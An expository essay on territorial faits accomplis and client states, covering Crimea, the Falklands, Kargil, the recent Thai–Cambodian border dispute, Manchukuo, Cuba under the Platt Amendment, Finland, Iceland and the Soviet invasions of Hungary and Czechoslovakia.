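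On 28 February 2014, Ukraine's acting defence minister told the security council that the country could assemble about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers, according to minutes the government released two years later. Officials also reported that the American and German governments were urging restraint because they feared Russia would use any resistance as a pretext for a full-scale invasion. In the threshold calculation, if the chance of success is only 0.05 and the losses from war are 30, a government will give up land worth up to 600. Fighting over Crimea also risked the loss of much more of Ukraine, so Russia's success there depended on an implied threat as well as on speed.

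### Gambles that led to war

Argentina's military government had fairly good reasons to think Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and lay some 13,000 kilometres from London. British ministers had spent years looking for a way to transfer sovereignty, and in 1981 they announced that they would withdraw the one naval ship they regularly kept in the area. Argentina had also made a smaller seizure in 1976, when it set up a station on Southern Thule, a remote British-claimed island to the south-east. Britain protested but left the station alone.

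Argentina's landing in the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982 followed the usual method closely. Its troops had orders to avoid killing anyone on the British side, and the small force of Royal Marines surrendered that day, having lost no one. The plan was to leave a modest garrison and negotiate. Britain's first ships sailed within three days, and the war that followed killed 649 Argentines and 255 British servicemen. The islands' material value could hardly have justified this. The junta seems to have judged correctly how little Britain had valued the islands before the invasion, but it misjudged how far Britain would go to avoid losing them to one. Giving them up threatened to bring down Margaret Thatcher's government and would have rewarded the use of force.

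Pakistan's operation near Kargil in the winter of 1998–99 looked even safer. Indian soldiers left their highest posts along the line dividing Kashmir each winter, and this time Pakistani troops moved into the empty positions. These had no inhabitants and, at that moment, no garrison, the usual features of a seizure without bloodshed. India had also set an encouraging precedent in 1984, when it occupied the heights above the nearby Siachen Glacier and Pakistan failed to dislodge it. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan's planners apparently expected this to limit India's response.

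But the ridges overlooked the main road supplying Indian forces in Ladakh, so they mattered far more to India than their few square kilometres would suggest. India attacked uphill with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and lost more than 500 soldiers. It kept its forces on its own side of the line, which made it easier for the United States to blame Pakistan and press it to withdraw. By July India had retaken many of the peaks, and Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to pull back. Altman notes that, as of 2018, nuclear powers had fought each other only twice, in this conflict and in 1969, when China and the Soviet Union fought over a river island.

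In both wars the attacker relied on the victim's earlier acceptance of a loss, or on its own acceptance of a similar loss. The leaders who took the Tunbs and Crimea also had to guess how others would respond, so such reasoning was less foolish than it can seem in hindsight. *The Future of Conquest* (Altman 2021) warns that many of the most dangerous places for a wrong guess involve China or Russia on one side and an American ally on the other.

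### Why states want such small places

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, remarked that not a blade of grass grew in Aksai Chin, the high plateau over which India and China fought in 1962. A member of parliament pointed to his own head, said that nothing grew there either, and asked whether he should give it away. The exchange illustrates the puzzle of why states seize such land, since many of the places they have taken since 1945 have little value beyond ownership itself.

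Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither resources nor ethnic ties to the inhabitants explain most of these seizures. States more often take territory "to be seen seizing it". Altman and Lee trace many attempts to officers who want promotion or political office and can build a reputation through a successful operation on a disputed border. Such attempts should be more common where the armed forces have more political power. The officers' ambition would also weaken deterrence, since a threat to punish the whole country may not stop an officer who stands to gain personally from a crisis.

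The Falklands and Kargil fit this account fairly well. A junta governed Argentina, and the head of its navy, Jorge Anaya, pushed hardest for the landing. The Pakistani army chief, Pervez Musharraf, planned Kargil with a few other generals, and how much Sharif knew beforehand remains contested. Musharraf seized power in a coup later that year. Crimea fits badly because Vladimir Putin was firmly in charge of the decision, and the peninsula had a major naval base and a large Russian-speaking population.

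*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* offers a rival explanation: the pressure comes from a government's opponents at home. In its formal model, a government that fears overthrow may take land its opponents want, even if the government itself doesn't value the land. In its statistical tests, domestic turbulence makes land grabs more likely. One of its cases is Argentina's seizure of the Falklands. Three days before the landing, tens of thousands of people had joined labour protests against the junta. That case can't settle the argument, because the junta was both military and unpopular. Better tests would be secure governments with ambitious officers, or civilian governments in trouble whose armies stay out of politics.

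Older strategic motives persist. Altman points out that most South Asian land grabs, including Kargil, involve military roads, though seizures elsewhere rarely do. He doubts that a road fully explains China's advance in Ladakh, where Chinese troops moved closer to an Indian road but did not cut it.

### The Thai–Cambodian border in 2025 and 2026

Thailand and Cambodia fought twice along their border in 2025, over a dispute that dates from French colonial rule in Cambodia. After a ceasefire took effect on 27 December, Cambodian officials accused Thai troops of consolidating control over land on the Cambodian side. On 7 February 2026, Thai forces placed shipping containers in a village in Pursat province, strung barbed wire and raised the Thai flag, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Strongly Rejects Thai Military's Attempts to Create Fait Accompli* (2026). The agency is owned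 by the Cambodian state, so this is one side's account.

Cambodia has complained of many small steps. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Protests Thailand's Continued Border Encroachment, Calls for Immediate Cessation* (2026) reports that Thai soldiers laid barbed wire in two more places on 2 July. Cambodia protested that this broke both the ceasefire terms and a 2000 agreement on surveying the border. In August, observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations visited another area, around the Boeung Trakoun checkpoint. According to Cambodian defence ministry figures in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Thai Military's 44 Containers in Boeung Trakoun Area* (2026), 44 containers at 14 locations there kept 7,873 civilians from returning home.

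Thailand rejects the charge of encroachment. It has said that some of the contested villages lie on Thai soil, where Cambodians fleeing war settled decades ago and never left. The Straits Times' *Thailand builds border wall after Cambodia clashes* (2026) reports that each government accuses the other of violating the ceasefire. Thailand has built a permanent barrier along part of the frontier. In July, AsiaOne's *Thailand presses on with Cambodia border fence after 2025 clashes* (2026) put the completed section at 1.3 kilometres, and by September there were 8.4 kilometres of concrete wall in Chanthaburi province. Thailand says the wall is meant to stop smuggling and other illegal crossings, and we cannot count it as a seizure without knowing exactly where it stands in relation to the disputed line.

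If Cambodia's account is right, the containers are a textbook fait accompli, although the earlier fighting may have made them easier to place. If Thailand's account is right, its army is securing its own land. Cambodia has declared that it will never recognise a border changed by force, which protects its legal claim to the land but doesn't reopen the road to the villages. Reopening it by force would mean attacking a stronger army over a handful of settlements, and through the summer of 2026 Cambodia relied on protests and observers instead.

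## What it means to dominate a state without annexing it

A government may want to control its neighbour without taking its land. A patron, meaning a state that controls another, can leave the other state's border and flag in place and still decide who governs it and which countries it may ally with. The controlled country is a client state. It is legally independent, but the patron can dictate or veto its main decisions. Client states are harder to identify than seized islands because every small state sometimes gives way to larger ones.

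### Recognition without autonomy

"Sovereignty" has several meanings. In *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again*, Krasner (2013) calls recognition by other states international legal sovereignty. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace settlement of 1648, means that no outside authority decides who rules the country or how. Domestic sovereignty is the ability to govern effectively, for example by policing a border. Krasner finds every combination of the three in the contemporary world. Taiwan governs itself effectively although few governments recognise it, while some recognised governments control little of their own territory. In his earlier book *Sovereignty*, Krasner argues that political leaders have usually respected the rules about recognition but have been much more willing to break the rule against interfering in each other's affairs.

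Krasner estimates that between a quarter and a third of generally recognised states lack either effective government or autonomy. This is a poor guide to the number of client states because it includes failed states that nobody controls. It may also include the members of the European Union, then 27, which Krasner says have given up their autonomy by accepting a common court and majority voting. If it does, they make up roughly half of the total.

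The political scientist Robert Jackson (1987), in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*, called recognised states with very little capacity "quasi-states", independent largely by international courtesy. Many were former colonies in Africa. They had what Jackson called negative sovereignty, a right to be left alone, but little positive sovereignty, the capacity to govern and provide for their citizens. *States and Quasi-States* (Jackson 1990) adds that since 1945 the world has put almost all countries into one legal category with the same external rights, whatever their capacity.

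A quasi-state, which has legal recognition but little capacity to govern, need not be a client. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations through the 1990s with no working central government, and no foreign power ran the country. Manchukuo, the state Japan set up in Manchuria in 1932, was a client with plenty of capacity, but Japanese officers decided how to use it. *The New Imperialism and the Post-Colonial Developmental State* (Duara 2006) describes it as the most industrialised part of Asia outside Japan, with a huge police force that carried out detailed censuses and inoculated people, sometimes at gunpoint.

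### Accepted authority and unchecked power

Two accounts of control between states differ on whether the weaker state's acceptance matters. *Regional hierarchy* (Lake, 2009) describes a relationship in which a dominant state provides order and a weaker one complies with its commands in return. Order means some security against violence, for property and for agreements. If both sides regard the commands as rightful, Lake calls the relationship authority, which can exist without any law that creates it. Hierarchy increases with the number of actions the dominant state may regulate. For instance, a state may accept that its protector can forbid alliances with third countries, but not that the protector can order it into a war.

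Lake finds that subordinate states trade more and that their protector is more likely to help them in a crisis. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, also finds that they spend significantly less of their national income on defence. This is consistent with a bargain in which they give up sovereignty for protection, but low spending alone doesn't prove one, because a patron may also forbid its client to arm.

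The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his account of domination on power instead of acceptance. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. He argues that a slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because nothing would stop the master from interfering. A dominated person learns to watch the master's mood and avoid giving offence. Pettit later applied the idea to states.

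If Pettit is right, a list of invasions will miss much of the domination in the world. If a patron has sent no troops for thirty years, it may have lost interest in its client, or the client may have avoided doing anything that would bring the troops back. To tell which, one has to ask what the patron would do if the client disobeyed.

### Clients, allies and puppets

*Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (Lake, 1996) places security relations on a continuum from alliance to empire, according to who holds the rights of residual control, which are the rights to decide whatever an agreement leaves open. Every agreement leaves a good deal open, so this helps to distinguish relations whose formal terms look alike.

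An ally keeps those rights. It may have made large promises, but its own government decides how to interpret them. A protectorate has handed over a field of policy by treaty, usually defence and foreign relations, and the protector makes the decisions in that field. In a puppet state, the patron has typically created the government and supervises its offices, so there is hardly a separate local government to give orders to. Puppets are therefore an extreme kind of client. Most clients have politicians with their own followers and ambitions, who run much of the country's daily business but can't uphold a major decision if the patron objects. An influenced neighbour adjusts its policy to what a stronger state is likely to tolerate, but its decision may stand even if it guesses wrong.

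Patrons often control a client through people who gain from the arrangement. *Indirect Rule* (Lake 2024) describes how a group inside the weaker state adopts the policies the dominant state prefers, and the dominant state helps keep that group in power. This can be cheaper than occupation, but Fordham notes in a review of the book that the allied faction may be expensive to support and may drag its patron into unwanted conflicts. The arrangement also leaves the opposing faction worse off, which gives it a reason to resent both the foreign power and its rivals at home.

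Four questions help to show how much control a patron has:

- **Who can remove the government?** Leaders who can lose office at a foreign capital's wish will try to please that capital, even when it asks for nothing.
- **Who commands the armed forces?** A government whose soldiers answer to someone else can't resist, and may not be able to protect itself from its own army.
- **Can the state leave the alliance?** If it can, it can put up with a good deal of unequal treatment and still have a remedy.
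- **What happens when it refuses an important demand?** This is the most direct test of effective control, the ability to make a decision that holds when a stronger party objects. But refusals are rare where the penalty is severe, so there may be few to examine.

### Manchukuo and the rules against annexation

Manchukuo had its own flag and ministries, and its head of state was Puyi, the last emperor of China's Qing dynasty. In September 1932 it signed a protocol with Japan. Suzuki explains in *Manchukuo* that Japan recognised the new state, took responsibility for its defence and gained the right to appoint Japanese officials to the council at the centre of its administration. Japan called this system "internal guidance". According to Duara, Chinese officials served at every level, including the top, but Japanese officials supervised them and answered ultimately to the Kwantung Army, the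 Japanese force stationed in the region.

Manchukuo's leaders had no way to leave the arrangement, and objecting to it was dangerous. Zheng Xiaoxu, the first prime minister, complained publicly about Japanese control and lost his post in 1935. The following year the Japanese executed Ling Sheng, a provincial governor who had also complained, on charges of conspiring with the Soviet Union.

Japan set up a separate state in Manchuria because annexing the region would have openly broken its international commitments. It had annexed Korea in 1910 with little objection from the other great powers. But by 1931 it had joined the League of Nations, whose members promised to respect each other's territory, and had signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and a 1922 treaty to respect China's territorial integrity. By claiming that the new state was the result of local self-determination, Japan could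 deny that it had taken any territory.

The timing also suggests that Japan had foreign opinion in mind. Suzuki reports that the appearance of a state had to be in place before the Lytton Commission, the League's investigators, arrived in the spring of 1932. Sources disagree about how early the plan was made. Suzuki says the Japanese military did not at first intend to create a puppet state. The IMTFE, the Allied tribunal that tried Japan's wartime leaders, found that the officers who staged the explosion of 18 September 1931, the pretext for the occupation, already wanted a new state "subservient to Japan". Both accounts may be partly right, since the plotters disagreed among themselves. Ishiwara Kanji, the Kwantung Army's leading planner, had favoured annexation. Four days after the explosion, he and his colleagues settled on a nominally independent state under Puyi, partly because the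 general staff in Tokyo thought annexation would go too far.

Duara gives more weight to nationalism than to treaties. He argues that Manchukuo might have become a colony in an earlier period, but Chinese nationalism had made direct rule harder, and Japanese officers needed local allies who talked of a sovereign state. International opinion about China's status also discouraged Japan from annexing the region. These explanations are compatible, since a local government could both reduce Chinese resistance and give Japan a legal argument. The surviving evidence does not show which mattered more.

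Japan's claim that Manchukuo was an independent state largely failed as a legal argument. The Lytton Commission concluded that no genuine and spontaneous independence movement had produced the new state, and only eleven states recognised it, according to a USC US-China Institute review of Duara's book. But refusing recognition did little to loosen Japan's hold, which lasted until the Soviet army invaded in August 1945.

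### Cuba under the Platt Amendment

Cuba is a second test of whether rules against annexation encourage nominal independence, and in some ways a better one, because the United States had set the rule for itself. In April 1898, as Congress prepared to declare war on Spain, the Senate adopted the Teller Amendment, in which the United States renounced any intention to exercise sovereignty over Cuba and promised to leave the island to its people once it was pacified. The United States took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, which the pledge did not cover, from Spain as possessions, while Cuba became a republic subject to American conditions.

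Congress set those conditions in the Platt Amendment of 1901, which Cuba had to add to its constitution and which became a treaty in 1903. In the text published by the National Archives as *Platt Amendment (1903)*, Cuba promised to make no treaty that would impair its independence, to take on no debt beyond what its ordinary revenues could service, and to sell or lease land for American naval stations. It also agreed that the United States could intervene to preserve Cuban independence and to maintain "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". The amendment did not say who would judge whether a government was adequate, so in practice the United States did. Cuban delegates accepted these terms while American troops occupied the island with no set date for withdrawal. General Leonard Wood, who ran the occupation, wrote privately that the amendment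 left Cuba little or no independence.

The contrast with Puerto Rico and the Philippines suggests that the Teller pledge changed the form of American control. Filipinos also had an army fighting for independence, so the strength of the local movement can't easily explain why the United States annexed the Philippines but not Cuba. But many Americans already opposed absorbing Cuba. The pledge may partly have reflected their opposition, which might have prevented annexation on its own.

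Cuba had much more self-government than Manchukuo. Cubans held elections, formed parties and staffed their own ministries. According to the National Archives, the United States intervened under the Platt Amendment in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. Between interventions, it could usually leave the government alone. In 1906 President Tomás Estrada Palma faced a revolt over a disputed election, asked for American help and resigned when the United States would not simply back him. American officials then governed the country until 1909. In 1912 marines landed during another revolt, although Cuba's president objected.

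Cuban politicians planned around this power even when the Americans did nothing. A losing party could hope that a revolt would bring in the Americans, who might then order new elections, while the party in office could present itself as the best protector of foreign property. Pettit's account would predict these incentives. The United States influenced Cuban politics in 1910 because everyone knew it could intervene.

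The treaty ended in 1934, but the formal change settled little. The year before, the United States had refused to recognise a revolutionary government under Ramón Grau San Martín, which had denounced the Platt Amendment. Grau fell in January 1934. In May the United States agreed with a successor government it preferred to drop the amendment, and kept its lease on Guantánamo Bay. Cuba's legal independence still had some value, because once the intervention clause was gone, Cubans had an internationally recognised state through which to act, while Puerto Rico remains an American territory.

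### Finland and Iceland

Finland during the Cold War is the hardest of these cases. It fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and lost both times, but the Red Army never occupied the country. In a 1948 treaty, Finland promised to resist any attack through its territory by Germany or a German ally, with Soviet help if necessary, and to consult Moscow if there was a threat of such an attack. It also promised not to join an alliance aimed at the Soviet Union. Finland kept its elections, courts, market economy and command of its army, though the 1947 peace treaty limited the army's size.

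Moscow could nevertheless influence who governed. In 1958 it objected to a coalition under the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm, recalled its ambassador and held up trade talks. The coalition resigned in December. In October 1961 Moscow asked for military consultations under the 1948 treaty. President Urho Kekkonen travelled to Novosibirsk to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Olavi Honka, the main challenger for the presidency, withdrew, and Khrushchev let the request drop. The conservative National Coalition Party was out of government from 1966 to 1987, in large part because other politicians expected Moscow to object to it.

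Finland could refuse some Soviet requests without serious penalty, as it did in 1978 when the Soviet defence minister suggested joint military exercises. It also made free-trade agreements with Western Europe. West German politicians used "Finlandisation" to warn against giving in to Soviet pressure, but many Finns believed their policy had spared them what happened to Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Finland was probably an influenced neighbour, with Moscow holding a limited veto over its alliances and sometimes its cabinets, though someone who thinks those are a country's main decisions could reasonably call it a client.

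Iceland, by contrast, kept control of its decisions while depending on foreign troops. It has no army, and American forces defended it from a base at Keflavík from 1951 to 2006. Either side could end the defence agreement after a review of about six months and a further year's notice. In March 1956 Iceland's parliament called for the troops to leave, and Washington agreed to negotiate, but the Icelandic government changed its mind after the Soviet invasion of Hungary later that year. In the 1970s Iceland quarrelled with Britain, a NATO ally, over fishing limits, hinted that it might leave the alliance, and got most of what it wanted. The United States withdrew its troops in 2006 over Iceland's objections. Iceland was dependent in the sense that its protector might leave, but it also had the power to make its protector leave.

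| Case | Who can remove the government? | Who commands the forces? | Can it leave? | What happens when it refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchukuo, 1932–45 | The Kwantung Army | The Kwantung Army | No | Officials lose their posts, or their lives |
| Cuba, 1903–34 | Cuban voters, but the United States can step in | Cuba, but American troops may land | Not without American consent | Landings, or refusal of recognition |
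| Finland, 1948–91 | Finnish voters, but Moscow can block some coalitions | Finland | It can't join the West's alliance | Pressure, though some refusals stand |
| Iceland, 1951–2006 | Icelandic voters | Iceland has no army; American troops defend it | Yes, with notice | The refusal stands |

### Where domination begins

One objection is that every state is constrained. Canada can't ignore the United States, and governments that borrow from the International Monetary Fund accept conditions on their budgets. Krasner points out that the great powers made minority rights a condition of recognising the successor states of the Ottoman Empire, from Greece in 1832 to Turkey in 1923. If such constraints count as domination, nearly every state has been dominated, and the word no longer distinguishes Manchukuo from Canada.

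Lake argues that some constraints are authority that the weaker side accepts as legitimate. This explains why an alliance with an unequal command structure need not be an empire. But acceptance is hard to observe, and a patron can manufacture it, as when Cuba's convention voted for the Platt Amendment and Manchukuo's ministers signed their protocol.

The same problem affects Lake's measures. Lake estimates American security hierarchy from the number of American troops relative to a country's population, and from how many allies the country has that are not also American allies. Higher scores mean more subordination, so on the second measure a country with four such allies scores 0.25 and one with ten scores 0.1. Panama ranked as the most subordinate state in 1995, six years after American troops overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Many Panamanians welcomed the invasion, and the evident winner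 of the election Noriega had annulled took office, but the score would have been just as high without this acceptance. Iceland would also score high, with several thousand American troops among little more than 200,000 people and no allies outside NATO. These indicators measure dependence well, but not whether the weaker state could refuse.

Lake also argues that a patron can keep some of its authority after losing support inside a country if neighbouring states back the patron. The Organization of American States, for example, supported the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Such backing makes intervention easier to justify abroad, but it does not amount to consent by Dominicans.

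Pettit's test for domination is whether the weaker party can check the power it is under. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. He can keep you from drinking tonight, but he doesn't dominate you, because you set the terms and can end them. Iceland could similarly end its defence agreement, though with a longer notice period. Members of the European Union can also leave, as Britain did in 2020 after a referendum. Cuba had no comparable way out of the Platt Amendment.

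This draws a better line than Lake's, though not a sharp one. The Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, voted to accept a compact with the United States, which took effect in 1986. The United States has full authority over the islands' defence, and their government must refrain from anything Washington decides is incompatible with that authority. The islanders can vote to end the compact, although some American defence rights would outlast it. On Pettit's view, then, they have a check on part of the power the United States holds over them.

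There is also no world government to make any of these exits safe. The United States could have kept its base in Iceland by force in 1956, and Icelanders relied on the fact that doing so would have wrecked NATO and caused an outcry among Americans. If a small state escapes domination only when something is guaranteed to restrain its stronger neighbour, almost every small state near a large one is dominated. It makes more sense to treat domination as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the stronger state would lose by overriding a refusal. The United States would have lost an enormous amount in Iceland, while Japan had almost nothing to lose in Manchukuo. Finland falls somewhere between them, as it probably would on any sensible definition.

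Pettit also holds that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against being dominated. This would leave out many client states, whose governments depend on foreign support because they have little at home. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, replies that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, whether or not the state represents them, because the people lose at least their fundamental power to decide how their country is constituted. Puyi's government had little claim to speak for the people of Manchuria, more than nine-tenths of whom were Han Chinese. But they could not replace it with a government that represented them as long as the Kwantung Army stayed.

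## Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968

The Soviet Union sent its army against the governments of two formal allies, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. It took no land from either country. Both kept their embassies and their seats at the United Nations, and Hungarians and Czechoslovaks still ran the ministries. But both had been client states before the invasions and remained so for another twenty years or more.

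### How Moscow chose Hungary's leaders

The Soviet leadership had been replacing Hungarian leaders for years without using force. In June 1953 it summoned Mátyás Rákosi, the inventor of salami tactics, to Moscow and ordered him to hand the post of prime minister to Imre Nagy, a communist reformer. In March 1955 it changed its mind, and Nagy lost the post. In July 1956 Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Soviet party's ruling Presidium, flew to Budapest, told Rákosi to step down as party leader and proposed Ernő Gerő as his successor. Each time, Hungarian party bodies then made the formal decision.

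The historian Mark Kramer reconstructs these events from Soviet and East European archives in the Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on 1953, 1956 Crises*. Kliment Voroshilov, a member of the Soviet Presidium, called the 1955 change in Hungary's leadership "friendly interference" and a model for Soviet relations with all the people's democracies. Hungary was a client state well before the uprising, judged by who could remove its government.

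Events in Poland that October suggested how much a client could change without provoking an invasion. The Polish party was about to elect Władysław Gomułka, a victim of the Stalinist purges, as its leader and to drop from its Politburo the Soviet marshal who ran Poland's defence ministry. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, flew to Warsaw uninvited while Soviet armoured units advanced on the city. Polish interior ministry troops took up positions to defend Warsaw, and Khrushchev halted the advance. He told his colleagues that it would be very easy to start a conflict with Poland but very hard to end one. Gomułka promised to keep Poland communist and to stay in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Moscow then accepted him as leader and even let him send the marshal home.

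### From uprising to invasion

On 23 October several hundred thousand people gathered in Budapest, many of them demanding changes like Poland's. That evening state security forces shot at unarmed demonstrators outside the radio building, and the protest became an armed revolt. Gerő asked the Soviet embassy for troops. The Presidium agreed, with only Mikoyan opposed, and thousands of Soviet soldiers were in the city by morning. Khrushchev had asked for the request in writing, and the written version arrived five days later.

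This first intervention, with 31,500 troops and 1,130 tanks and self-propelled guns, failed. Armoured vehicles without infantry were easy targets for young people with petrol bombs, and some Hungarian soldiers and police joined the rebels. Nagy, whom the party had brought back as prime minister, declared a ceasefire on 28 October. His government now called the revolt a national democratic uprising instead of a counter-revolution and wanted Soviet troops to leave.

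On 30 October the Presidium unanimously decided not to use large-scale force. It issued a declaration promising to respect the full sovereignty of every socialist state, and the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, said the Soviet Union should be ready to withdraw all its troops from Hungary if necessary. The next day the Presidium reversed itself and approved an invasion.

The best evidence on the reversal is a set of handwritten notes by Vladimir Malin, an official who attended the Presidium's meetings. Khrushchev argued that the West would take a withdrawal as weakness. Britain, France and Israel had just attacked Egypt, a Soviet partner, and he wrongly assumed that the United States would support them. Reports of unrest were arriving from Romania and Czechoslovakia. In Budapest a crowd had stormed a party building and killed disarmed security men. Nagy had told Soviet envoys on 30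 October that he wanted Hungary to leave the Warsaw Pact. Kramer concludes that the Suez crisis sped up the decision to invade, but that the Presidium would have approved the invasion without it.

The Presidium decided to invade on 31 October, the day before Nagy announced that Hungary was neutral and was leaving the Warsaw Pact, so the invasion was not a punishment for that announcement, as people often describe it. Fresh Soviet units were already crossing the border when he made it. His earlier remarks to the envoys may well have influenced the decision. The public announcement was a last attempt to get outside help, and Nagy also asked the four great powers to guarantee Hungary's position, as the Wilson Center's *New Socialist Hungary* recounts. As an independent state, Hungary had the formal right to leave an alliance but could not use it.

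On the night of 3 November, Soviet security officers arrested Hungary's defence minister, Pál Maléter, while he was negotiating the Soviet army's withdrawal. The Soviet attack, Operation Whirlwind, began a few hours later. Nagy saw no chance of winning and was reluctant to order large-scale resistance, so most Hungarian soldiers stayed in their barracks. Those who fought, mainly young workers, held out for about a week. Nagy took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy.

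### Kádár's government

János Kádár, the Hungarian party leader and a member of Nagy's cabinet, had voted for neutrality on 1 November. That evening he left parliament without telling his colleagues, and a Soviet aircraft took him to Moscow. According to the military historian Horváth in *Once Again Sovereignty*, while Kádár travelled, Hungarian radio was broadcasting his appeal to the nation, which included the words "We reject continued dependence!"

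In Moscow, Kádár at first argued against an invasion. He warned the Presidium that bloodshed would destroy the communists' moral standing in Hungary, and that a new government must not look like a puppet. The Soviet leaders had leaned towards Ferenc Münnich to lead that government, but the Yugoslav leader, Josip Broz Tito, persuaded them that Kádár would be more acceptable because he had been in prison under Rákosi. By 4 November Kádár was prime minister, and the Soviet leadership had chosen him before its army retook Budapest.

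Estimates of the human toll differ. Békés wrote *New Findings on the 1956 Hungarian Revolution* (1992) when the archives had just begun to open.

| | Horváth | Békés | Cold War International History Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in the main invasion | 58,821, which he considers too low | At least 60,000 | Not totalled |
| Soviet losses | 655 dead | 669 dead | Nearly 2,300 dead or wounded |
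| Hungarian losses | More than 2,500 dead | About 4,000 victims, on Soviet figures | About 22,000 dead or wounded |
| Court sentences | 26,621 convictions | 22,000 people sentenced | Nearly 26,000 prison sentences |
| Executions | 229 | 280–300 | As many as 600 |

Horváth's count of executions is probably the most reliable, since he worked on the team that went through the court files of those put to death. Kádár told Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 that there had been 280 death sentences. The total for convictions includes people who were not rebels, since about 30 percent of convictions were for crossing the border illegally, helping others do so or similar offences. Roughly 200,000 Hungarians, or one in fifty, fled the country, most through Austria.

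Soviet security officers made many of the first arrests. Horváth says they had arrested 4,148 people by 19 November and took about a thousand of them to Soviet Ukraine. After that, Hungarian police and judges handled most of the arrests and trials, and Kádár made some of the most important decisions. In February 1958 the planned date of Nagy's trial was awkward for Moscow because of an East–West summit. Békés reports that Kádár offered his colleagues a choice between going ahead with a light sentence and waiting to give a severe one, and that they chose to wait at his suggestion. Hungary hanged Nagy and Maléter that June.

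This makes it hard to treat Kádár as a mere instrument. He could not have let Hungary leave the Warsaw Pact, but he seems to have had some freedom to decide whether Nagy lived. He also forced more than 8,000 officers out of the army, which then had to rebuild almost from nothing. In May 1957 his government signed a treaty giving the Soviet troops a legal basis for staying, which allowed the Soviet Union to say that they were there with the consent of the Hungarian state.

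### Czechoslovakia without a Kádár

Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968. In April the party adopted an Action Programme that promised freer speech, economic reform and more self-government for Slovakia, but kept the party in charge. Censorship largely collapsed that spring. Dubček knew what had happened to Nagy, and kept assuring Moscow that Czechoslovakia would stay in the Warsaw Pact.

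Dubček was offering roughly what Gomułka had offered in 1956, but this time it wasn't enough. Gomułka had told Poles to stop demonstrating and go back to work, while Dubček let newspapers and new political clubs say what they liked. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, came to believe that the Czechoslovak party was losing control, whether it meant to or not. In July the Soviet Union and four of its allies sent Prague a joint warning letter. A few hardliners in the Czechoslovak leadership secretly asked Moscow to intervene, in a letter that Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Crisis in Czechoslovakia Texts* dates to 3 August.

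The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian units crossed the border, while East Germany supplied little more than liaison troops. Radio Prague International's *The 1968 invasion* puts the initial force at a quarter of a million. German History in Documents and Images' *The "Prague Spring" Comes to an End* gives about 300,000, rising to 500,000 with later reinforcements. Even the lower initial figure is about four times the Soviet force in Hungary in November 1956. The Czechoslovak army had orders not to resist.

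The military operation went almost perfectly, but the political plan failed within hours. The hardliners had expected to win a vote in the Czechoslovak party's Presidium, welcome the troops and form a new government. Instead the Presidium condemned the invasion by seven votes to four, and the radio began broadcasting its statement at 1.55 a.m. President Ludvík Svoboda refused to appoint the hardliners' cabinet. Soviet officers had already arrested Dubček and flown him out of the country. On 22 August more than a thousand party delegates met secretly in a factory in Prague's Vysočany district and elected a leadership that excluded the main collaborators.

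The Soviet Union now held every airport and ministry in Czechoslovakia, but nobody with legal authority there would cooperate. If it had ruled through its generals, it could no longer have claimed to be helping a fellow socialist state. To keep that claim, it needed signatures from Czechoslovaks who legally held office, so it had to negotiate with the leaders it had just arrested.

Svoboda and several other leaders joined Dubček in Moscow for the talks. On 26 August all the Czechoslovak participants except František Kriegel, who refused, signed a secret document, the Moscow Protocol. According to janpalach.cz, they agreed to declare the Vysočany congress invalid, purge the management of the media, in effect restore censorship, and keep the UN Security Council from discussing the occupation. The public communiqué, reproduced in NZPA-Reuter's *Communique Text*, described a "free comradely discussion"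 and a "temporary entry of troops". Kriegel went home with the others only because they would not leave without him.

On 16 October the two governments agreed to a treaty that let Soviet troops stay temporarily but set no date for them to leave. Two days later the Czechoslovak parliament approved it with four votes against, and the troops stayed for more than 22 years.

Finding a more obedient leader took longer. According to the Wilson Center's *Inching into and out of the "Prague Spring"*, Dubček stayed in office until another politician could win Brezhnev's trust. In April 1969 his colleagues persuaded him to resign as party leader for the good of the party, and Gustáv Husák, who had supported many of the reforms, replaced him. Dubček became chairman of the federal parliament, a respectable post he held only until the autumn. In January 1970 Husák wrote to inform Dubček of his "resignation"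 from the party's Central Committee.

The government called its policy "normalisation". Over the next two years, about half a million people, around a third of the party's members, left or lost their membership, and many also lost their careers. Lecturers and journalists went to work as stokers and window cleaners. The state imprisoned some dissidents but did not execute the reform leaders.

Far fewer people died in Czechoslovakia than in Hungary. The Institute for the Study of Totalitarian Regimes' *August 1968* counts 108 deaths by the end of that year. Fraňková's *New evidence numbers victims of 1968 invasion* describes later archival work by Prokop Tomek and Ivan Pejčoch that raised this count to 137 and put the total by 1991 at more than 400. mok.sk's *Victims of the 1968 Occupation* gives at least 267 deaths between January 1969 and June 1991, which is consistent with these totals.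 More than 70,000 people fled in 1968 and 1969.

| Step | Hungary, 1956 | Czechoslovakia, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Gerő's request, with the written version five days late | Secret letter from a minority of the leadership |
| New government | Chosen in Moscow before the main attack | The plan collapsed on the first night |
| Existing leader | Arrested, tried and hanged | Brought back under pressure, then replaced after eight months |
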